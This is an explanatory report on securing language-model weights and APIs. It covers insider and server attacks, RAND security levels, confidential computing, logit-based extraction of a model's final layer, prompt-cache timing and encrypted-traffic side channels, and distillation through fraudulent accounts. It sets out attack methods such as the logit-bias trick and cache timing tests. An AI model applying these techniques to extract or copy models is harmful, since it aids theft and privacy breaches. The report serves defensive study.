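Developers treat protecting the weights as a separate task from controlling the endpoints. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has a deployment standard, which aims to make the model harder to misuse, and a security standard, which aims to prevent theft of the weights. A forum post from August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, explains why a developer needs both. Four companies had begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Classifiers on the API can block those people only as long as they can't run their own copy of the weights.

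### Ways round the API

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from security, government and AI companies and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Only a few involve the API, such as extracting a model from its answers or sending a prompt that makes the server run an attacker's code.

Insiders have the shortest route to the model's weights. An employee may copy the file for money, under threat or out of resentment, or may have taken the job in order to copy it. The experts disagreed about many attacks but generally agreed that this one is a serious risk. Some insisted that the number of employees who can reach the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise was to let more people work with the weights through restricted software and allow far fewer to access the file itself.

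An outsider with an administrator's credentials can do most of what the administrator can. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, which RAND cites, the attackers got in through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Keeping the company's own servers fully up to date would not have prevented that first step. A model provider faces the same danger if an engineer can manage the weight storage from a laptop.

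Attackers can bypass an API's access rules through the API itself, most clearly by exploiting flaws in the inference server. In August 2025 the security company Wiz reported a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used inference server. The chain began with an error message that revealed too much about the server's internals, and it could let an attacker without credentials take control of the server. Wiz listed model theft among the possible results. NVIDIA has since released a fix. That November another security company, Oligo, reported that developers had copied the same unsafe method of handling incoming data across many projects, including inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang.

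These reports described possible attacks, and neither documented a theft of a leading developer's weights. A commercial provider would also normally put its gateway in front of such a server, which removes some of the danger. But the gateway passes on permitted requests, so it can't protect against a flaw that a permitted request can trigger. Anderson's panel had expected the same problem with users confined to fixed transactions.

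Copies of the weights held by other organisations create more routes to the model. The best-known leaks of language models did not involve an API. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Several large developers now also sell their models through other companies' clouds. The weights run in those companies' data centres, so the matrix needs a row for the cloud company's administrators.

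A developer may not learn that its model's weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Saltzer and Schroeder considered relying on records of a compromise instead of preventing it, and compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They noted that computers usually show no such damage and that a clever attacker can alter the logs. They also observed that an army that learns the enemy has its battle plan can make the stolen plan worthless by drawing up a new one. A developer has no similar remedy for stolen weights.

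Some valuable secrets are not discrete objects. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) examines the methods and design knowledge behind better models. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An access matrix can cover the documents but not the conversations, so the report recommends compartments that leave few people knowing a complete method. Weights are easier to guard because they are large and hardly anyone needs to read them directly.

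### RAND's security levels and what developers claim

RAND's 2024 report also defines five security levels for model weights. Each level is meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of access |
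| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces for staff, with approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

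RAND also asked for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumed that a capable attacker would already know a way through some of them. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed widely about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for it, which divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them through devices that let data pass in only one direction. The design limits connectivity and prevents operators from freely changing the software, which would be hard to combine with a busy public API.

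These levels now appear in company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 policies that include security for weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended a RAND level, from SL2 to SL4, for each threshold of dangerous capability. These recommendations describe the security the company thinks it should have, which may be more than it has built.

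It is harder to find out what the companies have achieved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would mean protection against criminals and insiders but not determined states. RAND, in its 2026 work on algorithmic insights, says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" practices like those of the lower levels. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Since neither the SL3 rating nor RAND's statement is an audit, SL3 is best read as an informed estimate. The reported access to Mythos Preview through a contractor is a reason to be cautious about even that estimate.

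### Confidential computing

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit protects them only until a server has to use them. An ordinary inference server decrypts them into memory, where an administrator, or an intruder with the same privileges, may be able to read them. Confidential computing partly closes this gap with hardware that isolates a running program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the host operating system.

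NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a design for running a proprietary model on somebody else's machine. The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the host. On the host, a protected virtual machine starts and produces evidence of what it is running, including its firmware, its software and the state of its processors. The evidence includes a fresh random number, which prevents the host from replaying an old report. A separate verifier checks the evidence against the developer's policy. A key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after this procedure, called attestation, succeeds. Approved callers then use the model through a narrow endpoint, and the host never holds an unencrypted copy.

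This means the matrix can give the cloud administrator no rights over the weights, and hardware can enforce that. The same method can protect customers from the provider. Anthropic has published principles for a service that would keep prompts and replies confidential, the weights confidential, or both. A system that protects the customer's data doesn't automatically protect the model owner's weights, or vice versa.

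In 2024, nearly all of RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing was the next important step for protecting weights, though RAND thought it wasn't yet ready for production. By May 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, was calling it a "strategic imperative" in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026). The consortium's members include companies that sell the technology, but the paper says confidential computing isn't a single control. A company can adopt it on one server, extend it across the network or build it into its applications, and the benefit grows with each step.

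France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more reserved about confidential computing. It accepts that the technology makes attacks from the host or other tenants harder and reduces the amount of software a customer has to trust. But it does not consider the technology strong enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. ANSSI says anyone who faces that threat should avoid shared machines run by a provider they can't trust, and use confidential computing as an extra protection on dedicated hardware.

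The protected program also has to be free of flaws that an incoming request can exploit. Attestation establishes which program is running, and the hardware keeps other software on the machine out of that program's memory. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program gets inside it, where the weights are already decrypted. If a developer had approved the vulnerable version of Triton, attestation would have confirmed that the server was running that version, and the key service would have released the key.

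## What answers and response times reveal about the hidden model

Access control limits who can send a request, but not what the sender can infer from the answer. Even if a customer's permissions are correct and the weights file never leaves its server, the API's replies still carry information about the weights. How much they carry depends on what the API returns and how long it takes to respond.

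### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a problem that Lampson's own access matrix does not solve. A customer runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called the service, on confidential data. The operating system keeps the service out of every file that the customer has not offered it, but the service has to read some of the data to do its job, and it could then pass that data to its owner. A leak generally leaves the customer no evidence, whereas bad work leaves the bad results.

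The service might write the data to a file in its owner's directory, which access rules can prevent. Other routes are harder to close. The service can encode a few bits in the amount of the bill, which its owner has to see. On systems that prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. Its owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file and checking whether the attempt fails. The service can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the machine can detect the change in speed. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get a message through.

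Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because it exists to carry some information, and the machine's speed a covert channel, because it was not designed to carry any. He proposed letting the customer dictate what the service sends through both. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the service to an agreed pattern of activity, slowing it down if necessary. He accepted that this could be inefficient, and that some customers might prefer to limit the rate of the leak. Steven Lipner's reply, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), was more pessimistic. According to a Purdue University lecture on the two papers, Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

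Lampson wanted to protect the customer's data from the service. He mentioned that a proprietary service may also need protection from the customer, but left that problem aside. A model API has both problems. Its weights can leak to customers through the answers, which are a legitimate channel. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer dictate what passes through such a channel, but a customer who could dictate the answers wouldn't need the model. Customers' prompts can leak to other people through covert channels, mostly timing.

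### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it means for a system not to leak. SRI, whose researchers developed the theory, describes one party as noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. In a simple machine that takes commands from a secret user and a public user, the secret user does not interfere with the public user if deleting the secret user's commands from any possible sequence and running the rest never changes what the machine shows the public user.

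This definition catches the trick with the open file, because the attempt to open it fails in one run and succeeds in the other. Access rules can miss it. The Bell-LaPadula model, a well-known set of access rules for classified information, does not stop covert channels, according to Purdue University's comparison of it with noninterference. Noninterference is harder to check, though, because each run may look harmless on its own and only comparing runs reveals the leak. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* likewise notes that security properties involve more than forbidding certain behaviours.

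A provider can reasonably aim for noninterference between its customers. The travel company should get the same reply at the same speed whether or not a law firm sent a prompt a minute earlier. But a useful model can't have noninterference between its weights and the customer, because its answers have to depend on the weights. If swapping in a worse model's weights never changed an answer, nobody would pay for the better model. The provider can therefore only decide how much information about the weights to release.

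How much an API's answer can reveal about the model depends on the answer's form. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 1,700 bits, since each token is one choice among 100,000. If the API also returned the model's raw score for every possible next token, at 16 bits a score, a single token would come with 1.6 million bits. These are upper limits, and we can't tell from them which bits matter to an attacker, but the difference may help explain why the most successful attacks on language model parameters have used the scores.

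### Reconstructing a database from its answers

Database researchers faced the same problem earlier, with hospital or census records in place of weights. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. Callers choose a group of people, and the server reports only how many of them have the disease.

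If the counts are exact, a caller can ask about a group with Alice in it and the same group without her, and subtract. The server could add a random error to each count to prevent this, but Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors do not help. The attacker asks about many random groups, then uses linear programming to search for a database that fits all the answers. A candidate that is wrong about a large share of the n people will typically miss the true count of a random group by an amount on the order of √n. Errors well below √n can't hide a discrepancy of that size, so the search recovers nearly every record. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so an error of two or three in each count would give almost no protection against an attacker willing to ask many questions.

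Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues defined in 2006, grew out of this result. Let M be the randomized procedure that answers questions, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is 0.1, any output is at most about 1.11 times as likely with Alice's record as it would be with a different record in its place. This limit holds regardless of the caller's skill or prior knowledge, so an interface can guarantee it.

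Differential privacy makes answers less accurate. To answer a count with ε = 0.1, the server adds noise that averages about 10 people in either direction. That hardly matters in a count of 50,000, but it ruins a count of 12. Privacy loss also adds up. A hundred such answers together guarantee only ε = 10, which is very weak because one person's data could make a given set of answers up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The server therefore has to add more noise or stop answering at some point.

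A developer can apply differential privacy during training by limiting each example's effect on the weights and masking it with random noise. The guarantee then covers every answer the model gives, though the model's quality drops somewhat. This protects individual training records but not the weights because, by design, differential privacy limits the influence of any one record but allows answers to reveal what the records have in common, which is most of what the weights contain. To hide the weights in the same way, a provider would have to make quite different models give nearly indistinguishable answers, which is noninterference again.

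### Solving for the parameters

A caller can recover a simple model completely from its answers. Suppose a bank's API takes an applicant's income x₁ and debt x₂ and returns the probability p of repayment. If the model is a logistic regression, a basic statistical method, then the logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each answer gives the caller one linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b, so three suitable requests are enough to solve for them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used equation-solving and related methods on models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a company that sold machine learning as a service. When the probabilities were withheld, their attacks needed more requests but sometimes still worked.

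This is different from training an imitation on a model's answers, which RAND's *Model Extraction* describes and which needs no parameters at all.

Language models are far harder to reconstruct. Earlier attacks on neural networks changed a numerical input very slightly and measured how the output changed, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. It also has billions of parameters, arranged in layers that those attacks can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an attack can start from the last layer instead.

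At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the hidden size. The final layer, a table W with one row per token and h columns, turns the hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA 7B, which Carlini's team tested, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2, and let the rows of W be (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1). To get a token's logit, multiply the two numbers in its row by the two numbers in the hidden state and add the results. Three prompts might then give:

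| Hidden state | Logits of the four tokens |
|---|---|
| (1,2) | (1,2,3,4) |
| (3,1) | (3,1,4,7) |
| (2,2) | (2,2,4,6) |

The caller sees only the logits, but these show that the third set is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For the first token, 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2, and the other tokens work the same way. The three sets therefore have rank 2, meaning that only two of them are independent. More prompts would not raise the rank, because every set of logits is a mixture of the two columns of W. An attacker can find the hidden size by sending prompts until the rank stops rising.

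Computers round their numbers, so with a real model the dependence is never perfect. Carlini's team instead calculated the singular values of the collected logits, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On five of six open models, the drop came within one of the true hidden size. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the published 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

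### What the attacker gets, and what stays hidden

The same logits reveal the final layer W, but only up to an invertible linear transformation. For example, doubling the first column of the toy W and halving the first number in every hidden state leaves every logit unchanged. More generally, for any invertible h-by-h matrix G, the layer WG with hidden states G⁻¹x produces the same logits as W with hidden states x. The attacker therefore cannot determine which version the developer has, however many answers they collect. For LLaMA 7B, G contains about 17 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million in W.

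To check the accuracy of the stolen layer, Carlini and colleagues calculated the matrix G that best aligned it with the true layer, then measured the remaining error. On the open models, the error ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

This method doesn't work on the earlier layers because their calculations are not linear. A mixture of two inputs to those layers doesn't produce the same mixture of outputs, so there is no rank to count. The attacker also has only a version of the hidden states scrambled by G. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further. The final layer makes up less than 2 per cent of LLaMA 7B's parameters and can't generate text without the rest. Its main immediate use to an attacker is to reveal the model's width, which often indicates the model's total size.

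### Getting logits from an API that doesn't return them

No commercial API that Carlini's team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let callers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature for encouraging or blocking particular words. The team could recover all the logits by using the log-probabilities and the bias together.

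Suppose the toy model's logits are (1,2,3,4) and the API shows only the top two tokens. The caller adds a bias of 10 to token 1, which raises its logit to 11 and puts it in the top two with token 4. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so their difference is still 11 − 4 = 7. Subtracting the bias gives −3, the true gap between token 1 and token 4. The caller repeats this for the other tokens to get every logit relative to token 4's, and these relative values work just as well for finding the rank. If the API shows five tokens, each request reveals four new logits.

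OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right. To protect the weights of the last three models, the researchers did not extract those models' layers. They also agreed not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

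Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop somewhere between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. Known models of that width mostly have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The drop was measured, but the width and parameter count are outside guesses that rest partly on design convention.

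They also showed that the attack takes fewer requests once someone has worked out the pattern in the model's outputs. In the toy model, a caller who knows the pattern needs only the first two logits, because the third is always their sum and the fourth is twice the first plus the second. They estimate that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, knowing the pattern cuts the requests needed for one full set of outputs from about 20,000 to about 800. An attacker could publish the pattern for everyone else to use.

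### What providers changed

After hearing from Carlini's team, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already closed a cheaper route in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with an option called echo. That combination had returned scores for every token in the caller's prompt, so each request yielded many sets of scores.

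The attack can work without log-probabilities. A caller with only the bias feature can raise a token's bias step by step until the model chooses it, and the bias needed gives the gap between that token's logit and the logit of the model's original choice. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request when log-probabilities are available. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this difference in the number of requests, and doubted that it would be enough once the shortcut was available.

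Removing the bias feature would stop every method known in 2024, but customers use it to control what a model writes. A provider could offer a plain list of forbidden tokens instead. It could also mislead attackers by adding dummy columns to the final layer and feeding them random noise. Carlini's team did this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. But this only hides the true width, and it stops working once somebody learns to filter out the noise.

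*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that, even after the first round of fixes, the bias feature let callers of OpenAI's API find the log-probability of any token. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), few APIs offered token probabilities by June 2026, presumably because of attacks like these.

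The 2026 paper also shows that an API listing every token in order of probability reveals an approximate copy of the final layer, even if it withholds the probabilities themselves. Listing only the top tokens prevents this if the list is short enough. Parameter recovery from the largest commercial models has mostly ended because providers reduced what each answer contains. Stricter key checks would not have stopped these attacks, since the caller had permission to make every request.

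### Signatures

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers might want to keep some of this leakage because it is useful to honest people. Every model's logits lie in their own region of the space of possible outputs, so a customer can check which model produced an answer, or notice that a provider has changed the model without announcing it. If the region stays the same while the answers to a fixed prompt change, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

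An attacker who has recovered the region can make up logits that fall inside it, so this signature is weak evidence. The 2025 paper uses a finer pattern. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the final layer, which puts all hidden states on a sphere. The final layer then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. In a test with four open models, each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other.

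Every known way to forge such outputs requires an outsider to reconstruct the ellipse. The number of requests this takes grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed the ellipse for a model with a hidden size of 64. For a hidden size of 4,096, the cube alone is about 69 billion. They call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because nobody has proved that a shortcut doesn't exist.

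Rankings allow a stronger claim. In the toy model, token 3's logit is always halfway between those of tokens 2 and 4, so token 3 can never rank above both or below both, and only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur. In a real model, the orders that can occur are a tiny share of all orders, and another model is extremely unlikely to share them. Finding a final layer that produces a given set of rankings belongs to a class of problems at least as hard as NP-hard ones. That result describes the worst case, so Finlayson and colleagues also tried it on a small random layer of 128 rows and 64 columns. They could seldom fit a new layer to more than about 50 rankings, and when they succeeded with 48, the new layer could produce none of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

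This could help identify stolen weights. If someone posts a file and claims it is a secret commercial model, a few long rankings from the model's API would be enough to check whether the file could have produced them. The test is very sensitive because a single small training step changes the signature completely. It also needs much longer lists than callers are used to. The researchers needed the top 2,481 tokens for the ranking they tested to distinguish two closely related versions of the open model Olmo 3 8B.

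### Timing and shared caches

Lampson's first condition for confining a service was that it keep nothing from one call to the next. A language model on its own meets that condition, but the service running it may not, because many providers cache prompts. Processing a long prompt takes time, so they store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. The answer doesn't change, but its first token arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a quick response that somebody else recently sent the same opening.

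*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers, run in September and October 2024, for prompt caches shared between accounts. One account, playing the victim, sent the same prompt of 5,000 random letters between 1 and 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95 per cent and asked for a single token in reply. The researchers timed these replies and compared them with replies to prompts that nobody had sent before. A test used 250 timings of each kind and cost less than $9. The researchers reported a cache only if a difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

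They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared it only within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated. OpenAI's leak was in a model that produces embeddings, numerical summaries of text used in search. The timings also revealed that this model is "decoder-only", meaning it processes each token without looking ahead, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Only a model of this kind can reuse its work on the beginning of a text.

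An attacker learns rather little from such a cache, because they have to guess the opening of a prompt before they can find out whether someone sent it. Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt token by token, but they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each attempt added the attacker's own guess to the cache. The method also fails on short prompts. A standard form with a few blanks for personal details might be an easier target.

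At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. Giving each user a separate cache removes this leak between users and keeps much of the speed gained from caching, since different users seldom send long prompts with the same beginning. To hide the model's design as well, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay the fast replies, and customers would lose that speed.

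### Topics from encrypted traffic

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without having an account or breaking the encryption. Most chat services send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length or when it was sent. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether these lengths and times are enough to identify the topic.

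The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, varying the spacing slightly to keep caching from affecting the results, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of each response and trained three kinds of classifier to identify the target topic from them. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question not used in training.

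The reported score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 per cent when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82 to 84 per cent) and Amazon's models (71 to 78 per cent), possibly because some services send several tokens at a time. For most models, packet sizes revealed more than timing did.

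A real eavesdropper would be looking for a few conversations among a great many, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target in 10,000. They calculated that for 17 models an eavesdropper could find between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is shaky because the test set was apparently small. The published figures fit a set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations. At that size, with 20 per cent of targets found, a single false alarm would have cut the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real targets) from 100 per cent to under 5. The researchers advise a conservative reading. But they also found that more training data improved the attack, and a government or an internet provider could collect far more than they did, over many conversations with the same person.

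The researchers tested three defences. Adding random text to each piece lowered the score for one vulnerable model from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. For OpenAI's version of the same model, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8, and mixing in fake pieces lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 but doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested. The surest defence is to send pieces of equal size at a constant rate, which is essentially Lampson's remedy for covert channels, but this uses more bandwidth and makes users wait. NetShaper, a system from 2024, applies differential privacy to the size and timing of traffic and lets an operator choose how much delay and extra data to accept for a given ε.

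McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes by November. Some other companies declined to deploy fixes, and several never replied.

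## Copying a model's behaviour through permitted queries

Providers now return less information with each answer, which has mostly stopped outsiders from calculating a commercial model's parameters. But a rival may not need the parameters. Customers pay for a model's answers, and someone who collects enough of them can train another model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation, and they call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

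### How distillation works

Suppose a company has a mediocre model and wants it to repair software as well as a leading model does. It collects perhaps 100,000 faulty programs and sends each one to the leading model's API with a request to find and fix the fault. It saves the replies, and can discard the bad ones by running each repaired program to see whether it works. The company then trains its own model on the remaining examples.

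In training, the student reads a prompt x and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …].

A token adds about 2.3 to this total if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the student gave it 0.9. The total therefore falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new prompts more like the teacher. The formula doesn't use the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design.

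The original distillation technique, from 2015, trained the student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't return enough information for that, so he prefers to call the current practice synthetic data. The teacher can also mark the student's attempts, write exercises for it, or clean up data from elsewhere.

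Access rules don't stop users from copying a model's behaviour, just as they don't stop parameter recovery. The API exists to answer queries, and each answer can be used as a training example for the copy.

### Copying BERT for a few hundred dollars

An early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google had published for anyone to build on. Companies commonly trained BERT further for a single task and could sell access to the result through an API. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) built such models for four tasks and then tried to copy them, assuming that the attacker had the public version of BERT but none of the data used for the task.

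The attacker did not need sensible questions. Some queries were random words, and others combined Wikipedia text with scrambled questions. One query was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The attacker saved the answers and trained another copy of BERT on them.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Original's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
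| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes or no about a passage | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | Training failed | 72.7 |

The scores are out of 100 and come from tests on real examples, and the researchers based the costs on Google's prices. On three of the tasks, they also tried an API that returned only the most likely label, without probabilities, and the copies scored less than one point lower. Withholding probabilities works well against parameter recovery, but it did almost nothing to prevent this kind of copying.

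The copies matched the original only partly. On fresh nonsense questions about a passage, the copy made from Wikipedia text scored only 59.2 for agreement with the original. Much of the copies' ability came from the public BERT they started with. When Krishna and colleagues gave the same Wikipedia-based training data to a small model that didn't start from BERT, it scored 58.9 on real questions, compared with 86.1 for the copy that did. A distiller therefore needs a capable model already. The prices also don't apply to today's general-purpose models, because a label or a short phrase is much easier to imitate than a long piece of programming.

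### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies had no ordinary way to become customers.

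Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger figures. It accused seven Chinese developers and gave the total number of exchanges for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
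| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

An exchange in these counts is not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers did not know their text was going to an American company. One request relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian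 government database.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence. In February it cited matching internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence seems good, though outsiders can't check the counts because the logs are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. RAND researcher Austin Horng-En Wang suggested that making this argument might be one reason for the February disclosure, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

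Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and says they copied from versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. It says the copying began in late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

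The advisory adds official backing, but it isn't independent confirmation if the agencies relied on the American companies' logs. Some of its dates are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

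China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, so treating it as an attack is a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment by the time *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

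The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But common use of the technique doesn't rebut the more specific charge that these developers used thousands of false accounts to get round a ban.

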